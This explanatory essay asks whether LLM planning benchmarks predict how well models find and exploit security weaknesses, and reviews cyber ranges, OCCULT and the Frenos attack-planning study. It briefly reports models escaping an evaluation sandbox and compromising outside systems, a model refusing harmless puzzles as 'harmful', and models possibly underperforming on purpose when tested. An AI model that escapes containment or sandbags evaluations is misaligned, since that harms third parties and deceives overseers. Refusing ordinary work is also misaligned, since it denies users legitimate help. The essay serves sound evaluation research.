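# Planning ability as a predictor of how well language models find and exploit security weaknesses

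## The idea, and what would count as evidence for it

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and computer code and responds to text with text. The companies that build the most capable models test them for dangerous skills, including attacking computer systems. The main industry report on the subject, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), treats this skill as dual use because whoever can find a weakness can either break in through it or patch it. Still, every member of the Forum, a group of AI developers, lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its safety framework.

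Evaluators usually test how well a model finds and exploits security weaknesses by letting it try to break into a system built for the test. Scattered sources in the literature suggest that they might instead learn much of what they want to know from how well the model plans. Planning ability here means skill at choosing and ordering actions that lead from a starting state to a goal, and at revising the order when an action fails. Exploitation means using a weakness in a system to gain access or effects that its owner did not allow. The question is whether planning scores (the predictor) forecast exploitation scores (the outcome).

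### How evaluators test for hacking skill

A model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it has to work as an agent, running in a loop where it uses tools such as a command line and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and working procedure is called the scaffold. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists scaffolds among the things that make one model's performance vary substantially from test to test.

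The simplest test is a quiz on security facts. A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is more demanding, because the agent has to recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately weak system. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an agent can attempt a whole attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes ranges as the more elaborate format and the one that lets evaluators assess sophisticated reasoning and planning. The ranges of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are small business networks without defenders, and the agent starts with a foothold inside the network.

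All of these scores are imperfect, which matters if a planning test is meant to predict one of them. A CTF gives the agent a stated goal, while a real intruder faces more ambiguity. Some CTF solutions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Developers build their scaffolds differently, which makes one company's scores hard to compare with another's. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of offence alone leave out whatever help AI gives to defenders. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats even its long, multi-stage scenarios as only a "meaningful proxy" for the help a model could give an attacker, and a planning test used to predict such scores would be a less direct measure of that help.

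### A network of three machines

Suppose an agent starts on machine A and must get a file from machine C. A can connect to machine B but not to C, and B can connect to C. The agent therefore has to take control of B and connect to C from there.

To take over machine B and then machine C, a model needs some facts, such as what software runs on B and what weaknesses that software tends to have. It has to work out that B comes before C, and on a realistic network it has to do this while most of the network is still hidden. It also has to carry out each step, such as exploiting the weakness on B to gain control of it, because a correct plan doesn't provide access by itself. When an attempt fails, the model has to detect the failure, determine whether the plan or the attempt was at fault, and try something else. Planning ability covers choosing the order and revising after a failure, but not knowing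 the facts or carrying out the steps.

An example with invented numbers shows why this division matters. Suppose the chance of reaching C is the chance of choosing the right order, times the chance of taking B, times the chance of taking C from B. A model that always gets the order right but succeeds at each break-in one time in five will reach C in 4% of attempts. A model that gets the order right only half the time but succeeds at nine break-ins in ten will reach C in about 40% of attempts, ten times as often, even though it is the worse planner.

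Being able to retry after a failure narrows the gap. If the careful planner can make five independent attempts on each machine, its chance per machine rises from 20% to about 67%, and its chance of reaching C rises to about 45%. The true gain would be smaller because real attempts are not independent, since a model that misreads B once will probably misread it again. The example shows that a planning score predicts exploitation well only if the models differ mainly in planning. If they differ mainly in carrying out the steps, the score could measure planning accurately and still be nearly useless for predicting exploitation.

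Researchers who test agents make similar distinctions. Much of this work concerns penetration testing, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) describes penetration-testing tasks chosen to stress an agent's ability to plan several steps, retain context, use tools accurately and recover from errors. *PentestEval* (2025) scores deciding on an attack separately from writing the code that carries it out. The distinction between knowing and doing is older and less controversial. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) wanted *OCCULT*, a framework from the American research organisation MITRE, to provide more than all-or-nothing CTF results. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes the team as saying that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient".

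### Why anyone would test planning instead

Attacks on real organisations take many more steps than the two in the example. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a standard seven-stage model. The attacker studies the target, prepares a malicious tool, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software to keep access, sets up remote control, and then pursues the objective. Each stage relies on what the earlier ones achieved. The paper criticises AI evaluations for concentrating on exploiting weaknesses and often overlooking other parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance and evasion.

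Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, built its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* on the view that isolated tasks miss how decisions in a real operation depend on one another. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, the company observes that benchmarks for finding a weakness and writing an exploit are starting to saturate, meaning that the best models score too high for the scores to separate them. A full operation also requires the attacker to chain many tasks across trust boundaries, the points in a network where one set of permissions ends and another begins. If Irregular is right, the argument for planning grows stronger as models improve. Once every leading model can complete an individual task nine times in ten, the difference between them has to come from something else. How well they order the steps is an obvious candidate, and how well they stay hidden from defenders is another.

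Cost is a more practical reason. In early 2025, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy wrote in a call for research proposals that many important capabilities are expensive and difficult to evaluate reliably. It asked for work on how capabilities relate to one another, so that evaluators could use cheap tests to decide when to run costly ones and perhaps, "most ambitiously", predict important capabilities from simpler tests. A cyber range needs machines, software, security experts and hours of agent time, while a planning puzzle needs only a text file and a program that checks the answer.

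Testing directly for hacking ability also carries risks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how testing for a dangerous capability can spread it. Published results may encourage others to build the same capability, outsiders can train models on the test questions, and attackers can use the methods that draw out a model's full ability. A test can also cause harm directly. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. A planning puzzle about moving crates between warehouses carries much less of this risk, although a capable agent with access to tools needs containment whatever the task.

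The remaining reason to use a planning score is early warning, but the case for this has weakened. The score gives warning only if planning improves long enough before exploitation does for somebody to act. For the strongest models, much of that time has passed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 report by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on a realistic simulated business attack to completing more than half of it. By July 2026, a joint British and American government assessment found that the strongest closed models completed a whole attack scenario in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download), did so in one attempt out of ten. A planning score might still be useful for models at Kimi K3's level,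 or for attacks harder than any in current cyber ranges.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea has no clear founder. The view that breaking into networks is a kind of planning is older than today's language models. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) cites a 2013 paper titled "Penetration testing== pomdp solving?". A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of a problem in which a planner has to act without seeing the full state of the world, such as an agent on A that has not yet discovered C. That tradition used planning programs to find attacks, but did not use planning scores to judge how dangerous a program was.

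*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which did much to set the agenda for dangerous-capability testing, lists cyber-offence and long-horizon planning separately in its table of nine dangerous capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues describe long-horizon planning as making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, and doing so in novel settings without much trial and error. They describe cyber-offence as discovering and exploiting weaknesses, evading detection, and making effective decisions once inside a network. Making decisions inside a network overlaps with planning, but they do not propose either capability as an indicator of the other. For early warning, they propose studying weaker models before training a stronger one. TakeOverBench, an online tracker that draws on their list, tracks the two capabilities with unrelated benchmarks.

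Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a later document that classifies attack skills, contains the plainest statement that planning is a bottleneck: weak planning and orchestration commonly hold back AI systems in attack scenarios. Yet Irregular leaves planning out of the classification because it considers planning not specific to security. The company treats coding the same way. It grants that coding skill probably correlates with hacking skill, but sees no good place to draw the line, since the same logic could justify testing a model's English. That is a fair objection to using any general skill as a predictor, and planning is a very general skill.

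*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) claims that better reasoning directly correlates with higher cyber-offence risk. However, reasoning is broader than planning, and the paper's warning thresholds are based on scores from two cyber benchmarks, neither of which is a reasoning test. The Frontier Model Forum lists help with "attack planning" as an indicator that a model may have crossed a danger threshold, but its examples are gathering public information about threats and collecting information on targets. In the three-machine network, these would be closer to finding out about B than to deciding to go through it. Microsoft's framework, which the Forum reproduces, comes closest to placing planning earlier than attack. Its medium risk level covers partial automation of tasks such as "generic target identification and planning (but not execution)", while its high level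 covers models that give real help with destructive attacks. But this is a ranking of risks, and Microsoft does not suggest that a general planning test could replace a cyber test.

Although Open Philanthropy was interested in cheap predictors, it said in the same call that it generally preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of their general precursors, and gave the example that cyber-offence evaluations are better than coding evaluations. The proposal to predict hacking ability from a planning score is therefore best understood as a combination of these ideas. It has sympathisers, but nobody has yet written a detailed defence of it.

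### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement "planning predicts exploitation" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The correlation claim is that models with higher planning scores also tend to exploit more weaknesses. To test it, researchers would give many models a planning test and an exploitation test under the same conditions and see whether the two rankings agree. The models should come from several developers, because successive versions of one product are not really independent cases. Neither test should be so easy or so hard that most models get similar scores near the top or bottom. No known study does this with a general planning benchmark across many models, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

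The added-value claim is that a planning score improves predictions of exploitation beyond what general capability alone allows. General capability is the shared component of benchmark performance, which is why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Shevlane and colleagues expected results on dangerous capabilities to correlate often with a model's overall capabilities. If so, almost any hard test, even of algebra or law, would also correlate with hacking. The useful comparison is therefore whether, of two models with equal general capability, the one that plans better breaks into more systems. To test this across many models, researchers would forecast exploitation once from general capability alone and once with the planning score added, then check both forecasts against models not used to build them. If adding the score doesn't improve the forecast, the planning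 test may still be cheap to run, but it adds no predictive information beyond general capability.

The causal claim is that better planning produces more exploitation. Researchers have to intervene to test this, because correlations cannot settle it, however many models they cover. They can keep the model fixed and give it a better plan, or let the model plan and have other software carry out the steps. Early work of this kind shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of planning. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a 2024 system by Fang and colleagues in which a planning agent divided up the work and passed it to specialised agents. The system exploited previously unknown weaknesses that single agents could not, but it added specialists as well as a planner, so the result alone does not show which addition was responsible. Campus Technology's *Research*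 (2025) quotes Brian Singer of Carnegie Mellon University as saying that language models are close to operational attack capability "once a proper planning and execution pipeline is provided". His remark also combines planning with execution, so it does not isolate the effect of planning.

The causal claim needs the strongest evidence, but it does not imply the other two. Planning could cause exploitation and still fail to predict it if all the models planned about equally well, or if the scaffold did the planning for them. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, traced one class of agent failures to a cause that was largely the same whichever model the agent used. The agents judged the difficulty of tasks poorly, and so spent their effort on unpromising routes. A weakness that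 all models share may be well worth fixing, but it can't be used to rank them.

Planning matters little for triggering a single known weakness on B and much more for getting from A to C, so evidence about one of these tasks doesn't establish a claim about the other. Planning ability could correlate strongly with range results even if good planners don't write better exploits. It could also correlate weakly with results on single-weakness tests and still be important in a long attack.

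### Capacity, not willingness

All three claims concern what a model can do, not whether it would attack anything unprompted or agree to when asked. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so. CSIS gives the example of an obedient model that has no harmful aims of its own but is dangerous because it helps a malicious user. A planning score could at most be evidence of capability.

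The distinction matters in practice because willingness can affect the scores. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses to attack machine B scores zero for exploitation however able it is, but will still solve a puzzle about crates. A study comparing the two scores would then find a gap between planning and hacking that reflects only safety training. For this reason, developers often run cyber tests before they apply safety measures, and *Sovereign by necessity?* records that evaluators in the joint government assessment of July 2026 tested the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, in either planning or hacking, and switching off the safeguards would not prevent this.

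## Planning puzzles with checkable answers: PlanBench and later tests

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for action sequences in a formally described world with known rules, is the easiest source of a planning score. One program can generate thousands of puzzles and another can check the answers, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned these puzzles into a benchmark for language models. At the time, most claims that models could plan were based on common-sense tasks, where a model might just retrieve what it had read.

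### States, actions and goals

A classical planning problem describes the world as a list of facts, such as "the blue block is on the red block". The facts that are true at a given moment make up the state. The problem supplies a starting state, a goal (the facts that must be true at the end) and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the state and the facts it deletes. In symbols, an action *a* is possible in state *s* if *s* contains everything in pre(*a*), and it then leads to the new state

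*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state meets every part of the goal. Researchers usually write planning problems in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A program called a validator then checks the plan by replaying it one action at a time.

In Blocksworld, a classic example, a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can only lift a block that is clear, meaning that nothing sits on top of it. Suppose the blue block is on the red block, the yellow block stands alone, and the goal is to have red on yellow. This plan is valid:

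| Step | Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift blue off red | Blue is on red, blue is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds blue, red is clear |
| 2 | Put blue on the table | The hand holds blue | Blue is on the table and clear, the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up red | Red is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds red |
| 4 | Put red on yellow | The hand holds red, yellow is clear | Red is on yellow, the hand is empty |

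If step 2 put blue onto yellow instead of onto the table, that move would still be legal, and so would picking up red afterwards. But step 4 would be impossible because yellow would no longer be clear, so the validator would reject the plan there, even though the mistake was at step 2. A plan that stopped after the original step 2 would fail in another way, since all its actions would be legal but red would never reach yellow.

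The network of three machines has the same form, because controlling B is a precondition for connecting to C, just as clearing the red block is a precondition for lifting it.

PlanBench contains 600 Blocksworld problems of this sort and 285 problems about moving packages by truck and plane. One of its eight kinds of task is replanning, in which something unexpected happens halfway through and the model has to produce a new plan from the changed state. This covers half of the definition of planning ability used here. But the model receives a description of the change, whereas an intruder would first have to notice it. *ACPBench* (2024) later broke planning down further, into seven reasoning tasks needed to plan efficiently.

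### Renaming the blocks

Blocksworld is an old textbook example, so a language model has probably read many solutions to it. Words like "block" and "table" also suggest what can rest on what. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues therefore made copies of their problems in which the objects, facts and actions are renamed with misleading words or random strings of characters. "Lift blue off red" might become "zorb k7 from q2". The legal moves and the shortest plans stay the same, so the renaming makes no difference to a planning program. If a language model solves the original but fails the renamed copy, it was relying on the words.

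That does not quite prove that the model was recalling an answer, because meaningless names also make a text harder to follow. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) measured the effect by replacing progressively more of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half of the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. It never declined to answer, and the extra failures were malformed or impossible actions. With only 40 problems, the margins of error are wide (roughly 52% to 80% with the original names and 26% to 55% with all of them replaced), so the size of the drop is uncertain.

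It is also unclear which version should predict hacking better. The renamed version measures planning more purely, but an intruder works with meaningful names and benefits greatly from remembering how similar systems have failed. A score that mixes planning with recall could therefore track exploitation more closely, but it would be harder to tell which of the two abilities explained the link.

### From GPT-4 to o1

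Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues found that InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems and GPT-4 solved 34.3%, although the problems have at most five blocks. Two years later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best conventional model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. No conventional model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names. GPT-4 solved only 10% even with a key that translated those names back into the familiar ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems because it said doing so would be harmful, so safety training can interfere even with harmless planning problems.

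The models ranked differently on the two versions. With one solved example in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far ahead of GPT-4 on the ordinary problems (57.6% against 34.3%) and slightly behind it on the Mystery ones (3.1% against 4.3%). The paper concludes that performance on one version does not clearly predict performance on the other. This is discouraging for predicting something as distant as hacking, though the Mystery scores are too close to zero to rank models reliably.

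OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, which generates a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. Its preview version, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. On a new set of copies with random names, it solved 37.3%, where earlier models had scored zero. It did worse on longer plans, solving 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in all three versions, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

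Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 unsolvable problems. It correctly identified 27% as impossible and wrote a full, unworkable plan for 54%. They point out that recognising unsolvable problems is useful in security, where a defender may want proof that no plan of attack exists. The skill should matter to an attacker too, because an agent that can't recognise a dead end will keep working at it. Deng and colleagues observed similar misjudged effort in penetration-testing agents.

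*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up on o1, recommends running a model like o1 in a loop with a program that checks its plans. This improves the results and guarantees that any plan the system accepts is correct, but an attacker has no such program for somebody else's network.

### Current models against planning programs

Later models planned better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which first appeared as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. These tasks are much harder than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than a thousand steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator checked every plan.

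The comparison programs were LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. LAMA looks for any valid plan and is the usual baseline in this research. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu were winners of the 2023 competition. Each program had 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
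| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA on the ordinary tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three programs. After renaming, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only about 6% fewer. The stronger models depend less on familiar words, so their scores are harder to dismiss as recall.

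One weakness of the renaming test is that a model may recognise the original domain despite the new names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success. By the paper's figures, the model solved seven fewer tasks after renaming in the four domains it recognised, and also seven fewer in the other four.

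The totals hide large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, while LAMA solved 15. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. The choice of domain can also change which of two models scores higher. GPT-5 solved 35 tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 20 in Miconic, a set of elevator puzzles, but 21 to its 28 in Blocksworld. An evaluator who wanted to predict hacking from a planning score would have to decide which kind of planning resembles an attack, because the total depends on which eight domains were included.

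Long plans are not always hard to find. Corrêa and colleagues observed that Gemini often solved Blocksworld by a well-known method, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. The method works for any number of blocks, and adding blocks only gives the model more to keep track of.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems that split into independent parts, with one target block per tower. The model solved some problems with more than 100 target blocks, while LAMA, limited to 60 seconds per problem, stopped finding solutions at about 25. The length of the model's reasoning grew linearly with the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens (word fragments) per step, which suggests that it was working through the moves one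 by one.

The paper describes these plans as near-perfect in efficiency, but its detailed figures are more modest. Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this series and found the shortest plan in 21%. When the researchers put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that the parts were no longer independent, the success rate stayed about the same, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10% and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Steps in an attack often interfere with one another, so this variant may be more relevant to security.

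### What a puzzle leaves out of an attack

*Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) traces the practice of writing network attacks as planning problems back to attack graphs, which map how an intruder could move from one foothold to the next and closely resemble classical planning in form. For the three-machine network, the file would list which machines can connect, which weakness B has, and the fact that exploiting it gives control of B. A planning program would solve this almost instantly because the plan has only a few steps, but whoever wrote the file would already have done most of the attacker's work.

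Much of that work is finding out what the network contains. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* notes that classical planning assumes a target that is fully visible, does not change by itself and responds predictably to every action. Penetration testing breaks these assumptions. Planners can allow for hidden facts by treating the attack as a partially observable problem, but the computation soon becomes unmanageable. According to *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), researchers who tried this had to split the network into separate problems with one target machine each. This split leaves out much of the order in which machines are attacked.

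Mistakes also have worse consequences in an attack than in a puzzle. A model solving a puzzle can try out moves in its reasoning text and discard the bad ones before it answers. An agent on a live network can crash a service or alert a defender with one wrong action. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models perform when mistakes have consequences, by giving four models the same 50 tasks in two forms. In the offline form, the model submitted a complete plan. In the online form, it acted step by step in a simulator and could check the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the run.

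Every model did worse online than offline, although the online form should have been no harder, because an agent can always work out the full plan first and then carry it out. GPT-4o did best, but its score fell from 78% of the solvable tasks offline to 40% online. The agents checked the state before only 7% of their actions, and about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended because the agent tried an impossible action. Across both forms, the systems recognised fewer than one in ten unsolvable tasks.

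For prediction, the order of the models matters more than the drop in their scores. With the simplest method in each form, GPT-4o came first both offline and online, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. The offline scores greatly overstated how well the models would act but ranked them correctly, which shows how a planning score could be useful for ranking models even if it is useless for estimating their success. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern, and a general difference in quality between large and small models would produce the same order. All four are also older models without long reasoning, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current ones.

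No existing puzzle tests whether a model can invent actions. A planning problem lists every action the model may take, and Blocksworld has four. Discovering an unknown weakness means finding an action that nobody had listed, including the people who built the system. A model could solve every task in Corrêa's set and still be unable to do this. Puzzle scores should therefore predict how well a model combines known techniques across a network better than they predict whether it can find new weaknesses.

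Evaluators usually give models the puzzles without tools, but an attack agent has a command line, so planning scores could underestimate what it can do. An agent that plans badly by itself could write its problem in PDDL and run the Fast Downward planner, provided it knows enough about the network to do so. The unaided score would then be a poor predictor of the agent's performance, because the skill the puzzle measures would no longer limit it.

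### Whether the scores still rank the strongest models

AIMS, a Stanford University group that publishes benchmark results, lists *PlanBench* as not saturated. That may be true of the whole benchmark, which includes renamed problems and older recorded answers, but models have had almost no room to improve on the plain Blocksworld set since o1-preview solved 97.8% of it in 2024. The best model tested on Corrêa's tasks left about a third of them unsolved, but the published results stop at Gemini 3.1 Pro.

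The most informative evidence on the newest models comes from *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026). Cheng and Ling tested seven models on 400 puzzles in which numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four board with one empty cell. Many of the boards also had some cells fixed in place. The shortest solution to each puzzle was known and took between 10 and 60 moves. Each model tried every board three times and had to give the whole list of moves in one response, without tools.

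Cheng and Ling split the overall score into three factors that are multiplied together. *R* is the share of plans with no illegal move, *Q* is the share of those that reach the goal, and *E*, which they call economy, is the shortest possible length divided by the actual length, averaged over the plans that succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 0.983 × 0.850 × 0.558 = 0.466 on the boards of 10 to 40 moves. *R* and *Q* separate the two ways the Blocksworld plans above failed, by making an impossible move or by stopping short of the goal.

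| Model | Goal reached, 10–40 moves | Goal reached, 50–60 moves | Economy, 10–40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 67.1% | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 64.2% | 0.558 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 10.0% | 0.629 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 11.7% | 0.615 |

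The three strongest models solved every board, including the longest, so the success rate cannot rank them against each other. It does separate them from the other four, and the longer boards separate the middle pair from the bottom pair more clearly. A planning test of this kind could therefore still help rank weaker models. Cheng and Ling tested no open-weight models, but a quick first check would be useful for those because few people evaluate most of them.

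The perfect scores depend partly on the choice of boards. Cheng and Ling kept only boards that the model could solve by bringing a tile closer to its place with every move, so that they could be certain of the shortest solution. Harder sliding puzzles require temporarily moving a tile away from its place, and the leading models might fail on some of those.

The leading models still differ in economy, meaning how few unnecessary moves they make. On the boards of 50 and 60 moves, Astra averaged 71 unnecessary moves and Opus 5.5 averaged 99. Extra moves carry no penalty in a puzzle, but in an attack each extra action takes time and gives a defender another chance to notice, so economy might predict success on a defended network better than the success rate does. Nobody appears to have compared the two as predictors. Economy can also mislead because it is measured only on plans that succeed.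 Luna and Haiku 4.5 score higher on it than Sol and Sonnet 5.5 but reach the goal much less often.

Evaluators can also switch to harder puzzles. On *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning and planning, GPT-6 Astra had the best planning average in the main comparison at only 49.8%, so the test can still separate the leading models. Every model did worse on planning than on reasoning, where GPT-6 Astra scored 59.5%. But a low score may reflect weak spatial reasoning as much as weak planning, and spatial reasoning has no obvious connection to computer networks.

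The same results weakly suggest that planning scores measure something beyond general capability. Claude Haiku 5.5 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on the reasoning average (19.9% against 18.6%) but behind it on planning (5.4% against 8.0%). A planning score can improve a forecast only if such differences are real, and these may be noise, since the gaps are only 1.3 and 2.6 points near the bottom of the scale.

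## Grading attack plans without carrying them out: MITRE's OCCULT and the Frenos study

To test planning in a setting closer to hacking than a sliding puzzle, an evaluator can describe a computer network to a model, ask for an attack plan and grade the plan without giving the model access to the network. This keeps much of a puzzle's low cost and safety while also testing some of the security knowledge that puzzles leave out. But the plans are harder to grade. A validator can prove that a Blocksworld plan works because the problem's files contain every rule of that world. No description of a real network is that complete, so a plan that works according to the description may still fail on the network.

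### OCCULT's three tests

OCCULT, the framework that MITRE released in February 2025, is mainly a method for writing tests. Kouremetis and colleagues wanted security experts to be able to contribute their own tests and repeat them on any model. The slides for *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, an earlier talk by Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2024), classify the tests by offensive capability, use case (the model's role in the operation) and the amount of reasoning required. Each test has to measure a particular capability in a particular role, so a high score for a model that advises a human operator doesn't count as evidence about a model that attacks alone.

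The team built three prototypes. One, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL), consists of multiple-choice questions about attack scenarios. According to the trade outlet Cybersecurity News, one version has 30 questions on 44 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. Details such as usernames and network addresses change from run to run, so that a model can't rely on a memorised answer. This resembles PlanBench's renaming of blocks, but it changes much less, since the technical vocabulary stays the same.

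DeepSeek-R1, then a new Chinese open-weight reasoning model, answered all 30 questions correctly, while the older Mixtral 8x22B got 60% right. GBHackers, another trade outlet, reported that DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% on a longer version with 183 questions, with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o close behind. The models scored lowest on two techniques for obtaining passwords, averaging less than 50% on each.

These scores are from early 2025, and nobody appears to have published OCCULT results for later models. The 30-question version wouldn't help much to rank those models anyway, since DeepSeek-R1 had already reached the maximum score. It is also a poor measure of planning, because models choose from listed answers and don't have to come up with steps themselves or fit them into a sequence.

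The BloodHound Equivalency test comes much closer to testing planning. BloodHound is a program that security testers use on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, computers and permissions. It represents them as a graph and searches for chains of permissions that lead from an ordinary account to a powerful one. In the test, a model receives data about an invented organisation and tries to match BloodHound's analysis. Each link in a chain makes the next one possible, so this is a classical planning problem in which the model can see the whole network. BloodHound also supplies the correct answer, so no expert has to judge whether a path is plausible.

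Few results for this test are public. GBHackers reports that Mixtral 8x22B scored 60% on simple tasks and did worse on complex ones. Cybersecurity News gives the same 60% as Mixtral's score on TACTL, so one of the outlets may have matched the score to the wrong test. Even if the figure is right, one older model's score can't show whether the ability to find paths through a network predicts the ability to exploit weaknesses.

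In the remaining test, models act as attackers inside CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation environment for cyber operations. The model has to respond to what happens as it acts, so the test covers more than a finished plan. Kouremetis and colleagues found that newer models in the Llama and Mixtral families did much better than earlier ones. They describe all three benchmarks as prototypes and the results as preliminary.

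OCCULT could still help test whether planning ability predicts performance, because the same models can take both its BloodHound test and its CyberLayer test. If the models that found the best paths in the BloodHound test also did best in the CyberLayer simulation, this would support using path-finding as a predictor. The comparison would need many more models than the original work covered.

### What the Frenos figures count

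Frenos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested 10 models on planning attacks against industrial control systems, the computers that run physical processes such as water treatment. Sabin (2026) reported the results in October 2026 in the Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Frenos did not disclose which models it tested, but the Italian news site Key4biz, in *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, describes them as six frontier models, two American open-weight models and two foreign open-weight models.

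For each full plan, Frenos told the model about the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the objective. The model had to use this information to produce a sequence of steps. The researchers then used a simulator to check whether the sequence would achieve the objective.

| Models | Plans that succeeded, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Three leading frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
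| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Key4biz's breakdown shows that the range of 17.9% to 31.9% and the range around 90% belong to different models. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish newspaper report, presents the lower range as the "full success" rate of the most advanced models, which wrongly suggests that these models produced workable plans nine times in ten but complete ones far less often.

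Frenos distinguishes between coverage, the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once, and consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. The percentages in the table measure consistency. Suppose two models each make ten attempts at each of ten paths. One succeeds three times on every path, while the other always succeeds on three paths and never on the rest. Both have a consistency of 30%, but the first has a coverage of 100% and the second only 30%. An attacker who can check plans safely before using them would get more from the first model, since one good plan per path is enough, but an attacker who gets a single try on a live network would not have this advantage.

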